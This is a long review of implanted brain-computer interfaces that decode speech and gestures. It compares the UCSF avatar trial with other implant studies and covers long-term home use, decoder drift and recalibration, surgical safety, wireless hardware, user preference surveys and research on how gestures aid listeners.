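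The Davis researchers also suggested training the cursor decoder on data that included speech. T15's decoder had been trained only on cursor movements made without speech, then tested on cursor movements made during speech. UCSF's reported benefit from concurrent training is consistent with this suggestion, but it doesn't prove that the same fix would work for T15, because choosing among a few gestures is much easier than steering a cursor continuously.

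### Whether the UCSF system is the first

NIH's claim that the system is the first to allow speech and body language at once depends on what "at once" means. Several earlier systems did more than one thing:

- The 2023 UCSF system produced text, a voice and a moving face together. But all three came from a single attempt to say a sentence.
- A Chinese system decodes syllables and tones in parallel, according to *Advances in neuroprostheses*. In Chinese the tone is part of the word, so this too is one attempt with two outputs.
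- Bravo-3's array could distinguish finger movements from code words almost perfectly, but she attempted only one of them in each trial.
- T15 did attempt two actions together. The experiment measured the cost to the cursor, though, and not how accurately a decoder could recover his words at the same time.

The 2026 version of T15's system comes closest to decoding speech and gestures at the same time. Card and colleagues describe a speech decoder that runs continuously, alongside separate decoders for cursor movement and clicks that T15 turns on with his eyes. The speech decoder can therefore run at the same time as the other two, and T15 used both speech and cursor control to work on his computer. But the researchers scored speech and cursor control separately, so the published results don't establish how well either works while he is doing the other.

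The UCSF claim holds up if it means that a person attempted speech and a gesture together and two decoders recovered both in real time, which none of these earlier trials reported. The system was not the first BCI to decode both speech and hand movements from one implant, or the first to give a user control of both. The outputs also differ, since a cursor operates a computer and a wave is meant for another person.

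### Ten phrases and open vocabularies

The trials' tasks differ too much to rank the implants by error rate. In the table, "surface" means an ECoG array and "needle" means microelectrode arrays.

| Trial | Participants | Electrodes | Possible output | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF, 2021 | 1 (stroke) | 128, surface | 50 words | Under 20 words a minute | 25.6% of words |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 1 (stroke) | 253, surface | 1,024 words | 78 words a minute | 25.5% of words |
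| Metzger and colleagues, 2023, offline | The same person | 253, surface | 50 fixed sentences | 101 words a minute | 4.9% of words |
| *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, 2024 | 1 (ALS) | 256, needle | 50 words, then 125,000 | About 30 words a minute | 0.4% of words, then 9.8%, later 2.5% |
| Kunz and colleagues, 2025, imagined speech | 3 with 50 words, 2 with 125,000 (ALS, stroke) | Needle | 50 or 125,000 words | Self-paced | 14–33% of words, or 26–54% |
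| Card and colleagues, 2026 | 1 (ALS, the same man as in 2024) | 256, needle | 125,000 words | 31 words a minute aloud, 50 silently | Under 1% of words aloud, 3.5% silently |
| Jude and colleagues, 2026, typing | 2 (ALS, spinal cord injury) | Needle | Keyboard letters | 22 words a minute for the faster typist | 1.6% of words for the faster typist |
| UCSF, 2026 | 2 in the avatar tests | 253, surface | 10 phrases, with 4 or 10 gestures | A few seconds per reply | 0% and 25% of phrases, 0% and 15% of gestures |

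A test with ten phrases measures whether the brain activity for each phrase is distinct enough for a decoder to tell it from the other nine, after training on many examples of each. An open-vocabulary test measures whether a person can say something new, so the decoder has to break speech into parts and combine them in ways that were not in its training data.

Results from the same person show how much easier decoding is with a small set of sentences or words. Bravo-3's word error rate was 4.9 percent with 50 fixed sentences, 17.1 percent with 529 and 25.5 percent with new sentences from the 1,024-word vocabulary, though the first two figures come from offline tests. T15's error rate rose from 0.4 to 9.8 percent from one day to the next when his vocabulary grew from 50 words to 125,000, even though his decoder had more training data by then.

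Trials with very small vocabularies can still be useful. *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who used electrodes on the surface of his brain to speak six keywords through a synthetic voice. He could still say all six clearly, so the system gave him no new words, but it showed that signals from the brain's surface could produce intelligible speech in his own voice. Similarly, ten phrases are enough for the UCSF avatar trial, which was meant to test whether speech and gestures could work together.

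Open-vocabulary scores partly measure how well the language model corrects the brain decoder's errors. In Bravo-3's 2023 tests, the brain decoder alone got 29 percent of speech sounds wrong, and the full system got 18.5 percent wrong. Gestures would benefit less from this correction, because grammar makes some words much more likely than others but offers little help in deciding whether someone who says "I'm fine" also meant to shrug.

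Participants in the table's open-vocabulary tests weren't asked to gesture while speaking, so the scores can't be used to predict how well open-ended speech could be decoded during a gesture. Bravo-3 has taken part in both kinds of study, so the lab could measure this by repeating the 1,024-word test with her and asking her to gesture during half of the sentences.

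## Long-term use, safety and hardware

Anyone who relied on a speech-and-gesture implant would need it to work for years, and would need a family member or carer to be able to connect it each morning without an engineer. The best evidence that a speech implant can meet these needs comes from T15, the UC Davis participant with ALS whom NIH identifies as Casey Harrell.

### Nearly two years at home

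Card and colleagues report on days 25 to 678 after the participant's surgery. He used the implant on 444 of those 653 days, for about 3,800 hours. At first, the trial's FDA exemption required a researcher to be present whenever he used it, which limited him to a few sessions a week. The exemption changed on day 281, and his care partners began connecting the system themselves. He then used it on 364 of the next 397 days, and his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day.

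The paper's abstract slightly overstates independent use by describing all 3,800 hours as hours without researchers present. Of the 444 days, 80 came before the change to independent use. At 3.7 hours each, those days account for about 300 hours, so more than 90 percent of the total was independent.

He produced 183,060 sentences, or almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. Saying that many words at that speed takes about 580 hours, or 15 percent of the time the system was on. During the rest he listened, worked on his computer or left the system idle. From day 358 he could control his computer's mouse pointer, and he did so for about two hours a day.

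He kept a full-time job throughout. He estimated, in written answers that Card and colleagues published with the paper, that he sent 20 to 30 one-line messages and two or three longer ones a day, and joined several calls on workdays. He also used the system to manage his finances, shop and direct his assistant. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he says the first successful speech session gave him only half of what he needed, because he also needed a mouse to work independently.

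The participant marked 53 percent of sentences as right at the first attempt, corrected 13 percent on the screen and rated 26 percent "mostly correct." The other 8 percent were wrong. The paper's headline figure of 92 percent combines the first three groups. He used "mostly correct" to mean that at least two-thirds of the words were right. One such sentence was "very decision because you will see so many jokes." A stranger would probably have understood fewer than 92 percent of the sentences.

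T15 also noticed that the decoder did worse on sentences of about three words or fewer, which give the language model little context. This could be a problem for a future system that combines gestures with an open vocabulary, since people often gesture while giving short replies such as "I'm fine."

His care partners spent about 20 minutes a day setting up the system. After that, he could use it for up to 19 hours without help. But he mostly selected its on-screen buttons with his eyes, and one of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that gaze control often fails in late-stage ALS. The equipment consisted of four networked computers on a cart, so he couldn't take it out of the house.

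The researchers also kept working on the software and logged 29 changes, from new decoders to a profanity filter. They made 25 of these changes after independent use began. The study is therefore strong evidence that a person can use a speech implant every day without a researcher present, but not that the system would keep working for years without a team maintaining it.

### Why decoders drift

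If the brain activity for a word gradually stops resembling the training data, the decoder becomes less accurate. Researchers call this gradual change drift.

The recorded signal can change partly because of the hardware and the tissue around it. A needle electrode picks up neurons very close to its tip, so even a tiny shift can change which neuron it records. The brain also reacts to implants by forming scar tissue, which can weaken the signal, according to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*. Electrodes age as well. Hahn, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants*, found that the recorded spikes (the electrical pulses of neurons) became smaller over the years, possibly because the insulation was degrading. The background noise shrank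 at a similar rate, so the spikes remained about as easy to detect.

Users also change over time. T15 gradually switched from trying to speak aloud to mouthing words silently, which altered the brain activity his decoder received. Practice may also alter this activity. When a man with paralysis repeatedly imagined the same movements, the pattern of activity for each movement kept its shape but shifted slightly in location from day to day (UCSF, 2025).

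Disease is the hardest cause to deal with. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes a participant in Utrecht who used a surface implant independently at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start communicating. Her use declined after about the sixth year, and she stopped at seven and a half years because control had become unreliable, although the team found no technical fault. She had ALS, and Hahn and colleagues cite her case when they discuss whether very late-stage ALS weakens the signals from the motor cortex. If it does, recalibration can't restore them. That possibility matters for Bravo-6, the participant with ALS in the gesture study.

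### How recalibration works

Rescaling each electrode's readings, as the 2023 UCSF decoder did, corrects for a signal that has become weaker or stronger overall. It doesn't help if the activity for "hello" has moved to a neighboring electrode, because the decoder's learned weights still apply to the old one. The software then has to adjust the weights using new examples labeled with the correct answers.

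Users can provide labeled recordings by repeating prompted sentences, but that takes time every day. T15's speech decoder learned from his conversations instead. Whenever he marked a sentence as correct, the software gained a new recording with a reliable label. After five or six new sentences, it created a set of adjustments for that day. The software trained the decoder on about two-thirds of the new sentences, mixed with sentences from three earlier days, and used the rest for testing. It kept an updated decoder only if that version did better on the test sentences. T15 could also choose to start the day with up to 20 prompted sentences.

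This background training had a serious bug until day 412. When the team fixed it, accuracy in everyday use rose immediately.

T15 recalibrated the cursor by playing a short target game, because mouse movements, unlike speech, don't produce a sentence that the user can confirm. He spent an average of 17 minutes a day on this with the original decoder and about 9 minutes with its replacement.

An avatar's gestures have the same problem, and few users would want to rate every gesture. Rouanne, Costecalde and colleagues (2022) suggest a way around this in *Unsupervised adaptation of an ECoG based brain–computer interface*. They added a second decoder that detects, from brain activity, whether the device did what the user intended. The software combines the outputs of both decoders to label new training data while the person uses the system freely. If the avatar shrugged when the user meant to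 wave, the second decoder might detect the mistake. It would need to be fairly accurate, though, because its own mistakes would put wrong labels into the training data.

Daily calibration might also be practical while the repertoire is small. Attempting each of the 100 phrase-gesture pairs once, at eight seconds each, would take about 13 minutes.

Another approach is to keep the decoder unchanged and transform the new signals to resemble the old ones. Activity across many electrodes tends to rise and fall in a few shared patterns. Software can find those patterns on two days and line them up, even if individual electrodes have changed. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, using needle recordings from two people who imagined reaching for targets over 1,106 and 871 days. They found that the underlying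 patterns remained stable.

### Surface and needle electrodes over the years

Surface electrodes should be less prone to drift, because each one averages over so many neurons that losing a few makes little difference. UCSF's *First ‘Plug and Play’ Brain Prosthesis Demonstrated in Paralyzed Person* (2020) reports that surface arrays are less sensitive than needle electrodes, but that their stability seems to make up for it.

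The robotic-arm study with Bravo-1 is good evidence of that stability. He spent two weeks imagining simple finger and hand movements to train the decoder, then practiced on a virtual arm before moving to the real one. He picked up and turned blocks, took a cup from a cabinet, and held it up to a water dispenser. Because the model accounted for daily shifts in his brain activity, it worked for seven months without adjustment. Months after he started, he could still control the arm following a 15-minute "tune-up."

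The participant in *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* had already used six spoken commands for three months without retraining. UCSF is therefore too harsh in describing earlier devices as lasting only a day or two without adjustment.

| Electrodes | People | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle, Hahn and colleagues | 14 | Up to 7.6 years | Electrodes detecting spikes fell from 41% in the first three months to 34% in the last three |
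| Needle, Card and colleagues | 1 | More than 19 months | Over 90% of electrodes still detected spikes |
| Surface, *Stable Decoding* | 1 | 3 months | Median accuracy of 90.59% for six commands, without recalibration |
| Surface, UCSF robotic arm | 1 | 7 months | Control without adjustment |
| Surface, five-year case in Xing and colleagues | 1 | 5 years | Still usable at home |
| Surface, Utrecht case in Xing and colleagues | 1 | 7.5 years | Home use for almost 7 years, then unreliable control |

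Needle arrays have lasted better than their reputation suggests. In the 14 BrainGate participants, the average loss of signal was small. Hahn and colleagues could test 14 arrays for decoding, and 11 of them carried useful information about intended movements throughout the study. For 8 of 11 arrays, the relationship between brain activity and movement stayed fairly similar for about a month, so a decoder trained one week could often work the next.

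Individual results varied widely around the average. Three arrays failed to give consistently useful signals. One participant's recordings deteriorated after her connector hit a headboard, and another's were poor from the start, probably because the surgeon had unintentionally left the wires under tension. The team couldn't explain some of the other failures. T15's percentage was much higher, perhaps because his arrays were newer and had a different coating, but one participant is too few to be sure.

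The surface-electrode results come from simpler tasks. A decoder that distinguishes six commands can tolerate more drift than one that identifies speech sounds for a vocabulary of 125,000 words, so the table doesn't show that surface electrodes are more stable for the same task. It does suggest that a decoder for ten phrases and a few gestures could go weeks or months between calibrations, although the public accounts of the avatar tests don't report testing this.

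### Infection, bleeding and removal

The largest safety record for an implanted BCI comes from the same 14 BrainGate participants. In *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface*, Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues (2023) counted every adverse event from 2004 to 2021, a total of 12,203 days (about 33 years) across participants. They classified 68 events as related to the device or the surgery, six of them serious.

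About half of the 68 adverse events were irritation or other skin changes around the incision or the connector. One person needed oral antibiotics for a skin infection. Nobody had an infection inside the skull, and no device was removed for safety reasons.

The most worrying events were seizures, which affected three participants. Two of them, both with earlier brain injuries, had seizures four days after surgery. Surgeons had seen a small bleed of about 2 milliliters around an array in one, and the other had missed two doses of a preventive drug. Neither had further seizures. The third participant developed prolonged seizures more than 18 months after surgery and needed intensive treatment. Doctors never found the cause, but the seizures seemed to start in the temporal lobe, away from the array. He returned to research sessions about four months later.

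Removing the arrays also carries risks. Five people chose to have theirs taken out, three of them without complications. In the fourth case, a piece of membrane and brain tissue about 5 millimeters across came out with the array, though the participant went home the next day with no apparent harm. In the fifth, the surgeon judged it unsafe to retrieve all of the thin reference wires. UCSF's surface arrays may be easier to remove because they don't penetrate the brain, but every participant who completes the trial will still need surgery to take them out.

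Rubin and colleagues' main safety measure counted only serious events in the first year that led to death, permanent disability or removal of the implant. None of the 12 people who stayed in the trial for more than a year had such an event, and the other two died of ALS before then, according to Mass General. A hospital stay for seizures didn't count if the person recovered.

Fourteen people are also too few to rule out uncommon complications. With no brain infections among them, the risk per person could still be as high as 19 percent, by the same calculation used for a decoder that makes no errors in a short test.

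The long-term evidence for surface implants is even thinner and, as Xing and colleagues point out, comes mostly from individual cases and small programs. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* puts the risk of infection from electrodes under the brain's outer membrane at about 1 to 3 percent, and of bleeding that causes symptoms at 0 to 4 percent. But much of the experience with such electrodes comes from epilepsy monitoring, where they usually stay in for days or weeks. Infection has less time to develop during a short stay, so these figures are a better guide to the risks of the operation than to the risks of living with a cable through the skin for five years.

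Electrodes can keep working even if the tissue is unhealthy or the hardware is damaged. Xing and colleagues describe an examination of ten needle arrays removed from three people after about three to six years. It showed damage to the coatings, insulation and tips, which didn't always correspond to a change in electrical performance. Safety checks therefore can't rely on the decoder's accuracy alone.

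### Replacing the connector

A connector through the skin leaves a permanent opening that someone has to keep clean, and overly vigorous cleaning caused many of BrainGate's skin problems. The connector also sticks out, so a knock can damage the connection, as happened when one woman hit her headboard. A paralyzed user also needs another person to attach the cable.

A wireless system can still need an opening in the skin. In 2017, BrainGate introduced a transmitter that attaches to the connector, which removes the cable but leaves the opening. To close the skin, engineers have to put the electronics and a power supply inside the body.

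The amount of data depends heavily on the electrodes. T15's equipment takes 30,000 samples a second from each of 256 electrodes. At 16 bits a sample, a common choice, that comes to about 123 million bits a second. A surface array that records high-gamma activity needs fewer samples, because this activity changes much more slowly than a neuron's spikes. With 253 electrodes sampled 1,000 times a second, the total is about 4 million bits a second.

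The implant could reduce this further by measuring high-gamma activity and sending only the results. Sending the condensed values that the 2023 UCSF decoder used would take about 0.3 million bits a second, which an ordinary low-power radio could handle. But the calculations also use power, and researchers would no longer have the raw signal for trying new kinds of decoder.

Power is a problem because the body has little room for a battery. An implant that draws 50 milliwatts would use nearly 870 watt-hours over five years at T15's average of 9.5 hours a day, about as much as 60 phone batteries hold. It would have to recharge through the skin. Nearly all the power it uses turns into heat, and engineers usually try to keep nearby tissue from warming by more than a degree or two. Charging produces extra heat, which can limit how fast the implant charges.

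The fully implanted surface system in Xing and colleagues' review lasted five years, and its battery still had a usable voltage at the end. But fully implanted surface systems for home use have mostly provided simple click control, which needs far less data than decoding speech and gestures. Sealed devices are also harder to repair. BrainGate researchers once fixed a failing connector with conductive glue, without surgery, which wouldn't be possible if the faulty part were under the skin.

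Chang's team is planning a wireless test, but NIH did not give a date or number of participants in its September 2026 release. Among companies developing implants, Synchron threads its wireless device through a blood vessel to reach the motor cortex. Healio's *No serious adverse events reported with Synchron brain-computer interface at 12 months* (2024) describes a trial of the device in six people. Users point and click with it, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*, so the trial provides little evidence about speech. A speech implant with hundreds of electrodes would need to send much more data than Synchron's device.

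### What a trial for approval would have to measure

The UCSF and BrainGate trials are still feasibility studies. In October 2026, Xing and colleagues found that FDA guidance covers the design of such studies, but that there is no tested standard yet for long-term follow-up of implant users. In an earlier review of 112 studies of BCIs for movement, only 18 percent of the studies assessed clinical outcomes. *Connecting Mind and Machine* (Valenzano, 2026) describes a group of researchers, companies, regulators and people with paralysis that is working to speed up development of these devices. The group was formed in 2024 with FDA participation.

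Trials would need considerably more participants. To show that a serious complication affects fewer than 5 percent of people, a trial would need about 60 participants with no cases among them. A review cited by Xing and colleagues found only 67 people with long-term implants in all BCI trials from 1998 to 2023, and they had many different devices.

The trial would also need to measure whether the implant improves communication in daily life. Participants could alternate between the implant and their usual aid, such as an eye tracker, for several weeks each, while researchers recorded how much they said, how often listeners understood them and how tired they became. Researchers could also record hours of use, excluding idle time. Card and colleagues didn't systematically measure fatigue, but T15 chose to use the implant often, which is good evidence that he valued it.

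For an avatar, false activations would matter at least as much as accuracy. A gesture decoder with 36 false activations an hour, as in the earlier example, would make more than 340 unwanted gestures in a 9.5-hour day. Researchers would have to count false activations while the user listened, ate and rested, as well as during prompted conversation.

Xing and colleagues propose recording every change to the hardware and software, as well as the burden on caregivers. T15's log contains 29 changes, so a single accuracy figure for the whole period combines results from several different systems. A trial could freeze the decoder, which would make the results easier to interpret but might let accuracy drift. Alternatively, it could specify in advance which updates the software may make on its own, and report results for each version.

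They also recommend testing a backup method of communication before surgery and recording what happens to each implant when the trial ends. The Utrecht participant's experience shows that an implant can become someone's only way to start a conversation, and that the person may no longer be able to use their previous aid by the time the implant stops working.

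## Surveys of users and studies of gesture in conversation

Adding gestures to a speech implant means more recording sessions for the user and more ways for the system to make mistakes. This is worthwhile only if people with paralysis want to gesture through a machine, or if the gestures help the people they talk to. But surveys of future users barely cover gesture, and most experiments on gesture are about a kind that the UCSF avatar probably can't make.

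### What people want an implant to do

In the survey closest to the question, *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication*, Branco, Pels and colleagues (2021) interviewed 28 Dutch people with locked-in syndrome at home. Thirteen had a progressive disease such as ALS, and 15 had become paralyzed suddenly, for example after a stroke. The researchers described a hypothetical BCI that always worked and asked each person to rank six uses for it. Direct conversation came first, followed by private conversation and writing, general computer use, and control of things around the home. Artistic expression and "emotions and facial expressions" came last, by a wider margin than random ranking would produce.

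This is some evidence against making expression a priority, but it is weaker evidence about gestures. Participants had to rank all six uses, so they may have wanted even the ones they ranked low. The examples for the emotions category were expressing feelings and emojis, so someone who wanted to nod or wave might have counted that as direct conversation. Many participants could also make some gestures already. More than 90 percent had some movement of the head or mouth, and just over half could move an arm, hand or finger.

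The same participants preferred to control a BCI by attempting to speak or move rather than by counting backward or reacting to flashing symbols, which suits UCSF's approach. But one woman, paralyzed from birth by cerebral palsy, said she could not imagine or attempt any movement.

British research suggests a stronger wish for self-expression. The MND Association's *My MND, My Needs* (2025) lists self-expression, autonomy and independence among the main needs of people with motor neurone disease, the group of diseases that includes ALS. The research included a survey of 925 people. LifeArc's *MND insights* (2025) draws on an online survey and a workshop with four people who had the disease and four bereaved carers. Participants wanted technology that preserves a person's identity, such as voice banking, in which people record their voice before they lose it. One person suggested "handwriting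 banking," so that typed messages would appear in the sender's own handwriting.

Handwriting doesn't change the words of a message, so people value some expression for its own sake. But the examples were a voice and handwriting, not body movement. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*, a review of communication aids, also describes a natural voice as highly desirable. A UCSF user might well want a voice before an avatar that gestures.

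There is more evidence about practical qualities. Brannigan, Liyanage and colleagues (2024), in *Brain–computer interfaces patient preferences*, reviewed 28 studies covering 1,701 patients. In four of the studies, patients ranked the characteristics of a BCI. Three groups put accuracy first, and the other, a group of four people, put comfort first.

People with ALS also cared about the reliability of standby mode, which ranked second in a study of 42 people and fourth in another of 61. A BCI on standby should do nothing until the user wants it, so caring about this is probably close to wanting few false activations. An avatar that sometimes waved when the user didn't intend it to would do badly by that standard, even if it decoded deliberate waves well.

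Four studies asked a total of 151 patients for minimum or maximum values. The table compares the medians with results from implants, assuming five characters per word.

| Quality | Median preference | Results from implants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 80% | 75% of phrases and 85% of gestures for the lower-scoring avatar participant |
| Speed | At least 15–19 characters a minute | About 280 for T15, the UC Davis participant |
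| Setup | At most 16–25 minutes | About 20 minutes a day for T15 |
| Training | At most 6–10 sessions | 48 sessions for one surface speech implant, 26 for one with needles |

The reported speed preference is probably too low. The highest answer available was 25 or more characters a minute, and in two of the studies the researchers had told people that existing BCIs typed about five letters a minute. Brannigan and colleagues point out that both could have lowered the answers. The limit on training is a more serious problem for a gesture system, because concurrent trials add to training that already exceeds what most patients said they would accept. T15's decoder needed far less training to get started, so this problem may shrink.

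Patients in several of the interview studies valued a BCI mainly for the independence it could give them from carers and family. Gestures can help with this even when the user is alone, by controlling a computer. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes 22 months of designing T15's system with him. The system's software can turn a decoded gesture into a mouse click or another command, such as scrolling, and T15 has used gestures as one of his ways of controlling the system. A gesture decoder built for an avatar could also issue these commands, which may be a better reason to have one than the avatar itself.

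### Acceptable surgery

People's willingness to have an implant depends heavily on how researchers ask. Six studies in Brannigan's review covered the subject. Patients preferred a BCI that needed no implant in four of them and had no clear preference in the other two. Of the ten people who gave Branco and colleagues an opinion, eight preferred an external device, and the other two were open to an implant if the hospital stay was short.

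Lin, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of brain-computer interface implantation surgery for motor, sensory, and autonomic restoration*, got a much more favorable response from 71 people with a stroke, a spinal cord injury or both. The researchers described an ECoG implant like UCSF's and asked about surgery to regain particular functions. Seventy percent of participants were moderately or very likely to have surgery for a basic hand grasp, and 98 percent for bladder and bowel control. But the researchers assumed in these questions that the implant would restore the function, and they expect far fewer people to consent in practice. Surgical risks worried 77 percent of participants, and 62 percent had concerns about long-term use and durability. Participants could mention speech only by writing it in as another function they wanted, so the survey doesn't show how many would have surgery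 to regain speech or gesture.

Users may care about the cable as well as the surgery. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* cites a survey in which people with high spinal cord injuries favored a wireless implant over a wired cap by 52 to 39 percent. The current UCSF system requires both surgery and a cable. In *Towards developing brain-computer interfaces for people with Multiple Sclerosis* (2025), participants preferred communicating to controlling a wheelchair or robotic arm, but favored devices that needed little or no surgery.

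People who have to imagine being paralyzed may answer differently. In *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*, a survey of the British public, 57.4 percent said they would prefer an implant if they were completely paralyzed.

The surveys also miss many of the people who might benefit most. Branco and colleagues included only people who could reliably indicate yes and no and answer open questions, and Lin and colleagues excluded anyone unable to answer their survey. None of the studies in Brannigan's review took place in a developing country, and one Japanese survey of 780 people with ALS supplied almost half of the review's patients. People with stroke were a small minority, although stroke had paralyzed two of the three UCSF participants. Two of the review's authors had financial ties to the implant company Synchron.

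Two British projects address implants more directly. The MND Association has publicized a University College London survey, the first on what people in the UK with motor neurone disease want from an implanted BCI. The Brain-Computer Interface Priority Setting Partnership has asked patients, carers and health professionals to choose up to ten questions for future research. Either project would be a good place to ask about gestures.

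### A thumbs-up and the size of a fish

A thumbs-up in place of "yes" is an emblem, a gesture with a fixed meaning that people can understand without speech. Co-speech gestures are spontaneous movements timed to the speaker's words. When someone says "I caught a fish this big" and holds their hands apart, the listener needs the words to know that the gesture shows the size of a fish.

A decoder that picks gestures from a list can handle emblems, which are gestures with fixed meanings, such as a thumbs-up. It can't handle the gesture of holding the hands apart to show the size of a fish while saying "this big," because the size is shown by the distance between the hands. For an avatar to reproduce that gesture, the decoder would have to estimate the position of both hands continuously and in time with the words. It would also need good signals for both arms, but the UCSF array covers only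 one side of the brain.

NIH's examples from the 2026 study, a wave and a thumbs-up, are both emblems. So are the shrug, raised fist and nod in the press reports, at least when people use them on their own. The participants also attempted the gestures on cue, according to Science and Technology Daily. The study therefore shows that a BCI can decode a deliberate gesture attempted along with a phrase. It didn't test the unplanned movements people make as they talk, so NIH's description of the results as "lifelike" goes further than the evidence.

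A person who has been unable to move for 20 years can attempt a wave when asked, but may no longer produce commands for the small hand movements that used to accompany speech. The team could look for these commands without building a new decoder. Participants could watch a short cartoon and retell it, with no instruction to gesture, while the researchers checked for activity in the arm area timed to particular words. Speech itself activates part of that area, so the researchers would need to compare these recordings with others in which the participant deliberately kept the arms at rest.

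### What a listener gets from gestures

Co-speech gestures can carry information that the words leave out. In an example from *The Role of Gesture in Communication and Cognition*, a speaker says "The batter hit the ball" while tracing a high arc in the air. Listeners learn the ball's path from the gesture, and may later report that the batter hit a fly ball. A gesture can also repeat what the speaker says, which gives listeners a second chance to understand it and is particularly useful in noise or in a foreign language.

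*Beat Gestures for Comprehension and Recall* summarizes a meta-analysis of more than 60 studies that lists other possible benefits of gestures: holding the listener's attention, building rapport and helping the speaker speak better. BCI users might not get that last benefit, because gesturing is an extra task that could make the speech signal worse.

*The Role of Iconic Gestures in Speech Comprehension* reports that a more recent meta-analysis found only a "moderate" benefit for comprehension. A moderate effect is conventionally about half a standard deviation, which would mean that the average listener who saw the gestures understood the speech better than about 69 percent of listeners who didn't. The meta-analysis pooled several kinds of gesture, including pointing and rhythmic "beat" movements. The meta-analysts attributed the modest result to differences in how researchers had run the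 studies.

A single experiment, in *Understanding Discourse in Face-to-Face Settings*, compared the effect of seeing a speaker's gestures with the effects of seeing the mouth and hearing clear speech. All three helped people understand stories. Clear speech had the largest effect (a coefficient of 0.21 in the statistical model), followed by seeing the mouth (0.13) and seeing gestures (0.07). Gestures helped whether or not the speech was clear, while seeing the mouth helped most when the speech was degraded. In 2023, listeners misheard about half the words of Bravo-3's synthetic voice with the larger vocabulary, so a face that moves with the voice might help them more than moving hands.

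As its title indicates, *Early or synchronized gestures facilitate speech recall* links better recall to gestures that come before or with the words. An avatar would have to keep its speech and gestures closely aligned to offer the same benefit.

Gestures can also mislead. People combine what they see and hear into a single memory, often without noticing, even when the two conflict. *The Role of Gesture in Communication and Cognition* cites research in which interviewers misled eyewitnesses by making a hat gesture while asking what a man was wearing. A false activation might therefore change how a listener understands a sentence. The listener would probably take a nod with the word "No" for a mistake, but would find a shrug with "I'm fine" believable.

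Almost all of this evidence is about co-speech gestures, mainly those that depict or point to something. It can't be used to predict how much an avatar's thumbs-up would help, because a thumbs-up usually replaces words or repeats them. The benefit could be smaller than in the meta-analysis, or it could be one that comprehension tests don't measure, such as smoother conversation.

### The case for emblems

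Emblems are useful even if they are only a small part of how people gesture. They are quick because one attempt can replace a sentence. Unlike a synthetic voice, they are also silent, so people can nod to encourage a speaker to go on, or raise a hand to ask for a turn without interrupting. Emblems could also help with a weakness in open-vocabulary speech decoders. T15's decoder did worse on sentences of three words or fewer, and a person can often replace "yes," "hello" or "I don't know" with a gesture.

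The avatar's delay weakens this argument, because a nod could appear after the speaker has moved on to something the user disagrees with. A gesture triggered by mistake while the user was listening could also look like a reply. Asking the user to confirm each gesture would prevent some mistakes but increase the delay. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* describes the same trade-off for speech, and argues that designers should first decide whether a device is for free expression or for functional communication, such as making decisions. A nod that consents to medical treatment needs to be confirmed, but confirmation would be too slow for a nod that means "go on".

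Many potential users can already nod, including at least two of the three people in the UCSF study. Decoded emblems would most help people with almost no movement left, such as T17, the man with ALS who could move only his eyes. In Branco's survey, people with fewer remaining movements tended to be more willing to consider a BCI, although the relationship was moderate.

An emblem doesn't need an avatar either, since a thumbs-up icon or a recorded "yes" would convey the same answer. To find out what the avatar adds, researchers could have the same people converse using text alone, text with icons, and text with the avatar, then compare the number of misunderstandings and ask both sides which they preferred.

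### Where an avatar would be useful

An avatar is well suited to video calls, where everyone is already looking at a screen. It could appear beside the user's camera picture or replace it. T15 joined several calls on a typical workday, so someone with a job could use an avatar this way every day. Avatars fit even more naturally into online games and other virtual settings, where the other participants have them too.

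A listener in the same room as the user has to choose between watching the avatar and watching the user. Peracha and colleagues describe T15 sitting in his wheelchair facing his desk, with the BCI's display mounted above his computer monitors. A visitor sitting across the desk would see the back of the screen, so they could hear a sentence he played aloud but would miss the avatar's silent wave. A second screen facing the visitor would solve that problem but draw the visitor's eyes away from the user. That could be a loss if the user still has some facial expression or communicates partly with their eyes.

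There is little evidence of what users think of avatars. The six uses in Branco's survey and the functions listed in Brannigan's review don't include an avatar, and NIH's release doesn't report how the two UCSF participants, or the people talking with them, rated theirs. A home trial could let users turn the avatar on and off, and record how often they still used it after a few months, on calls and with visitors.
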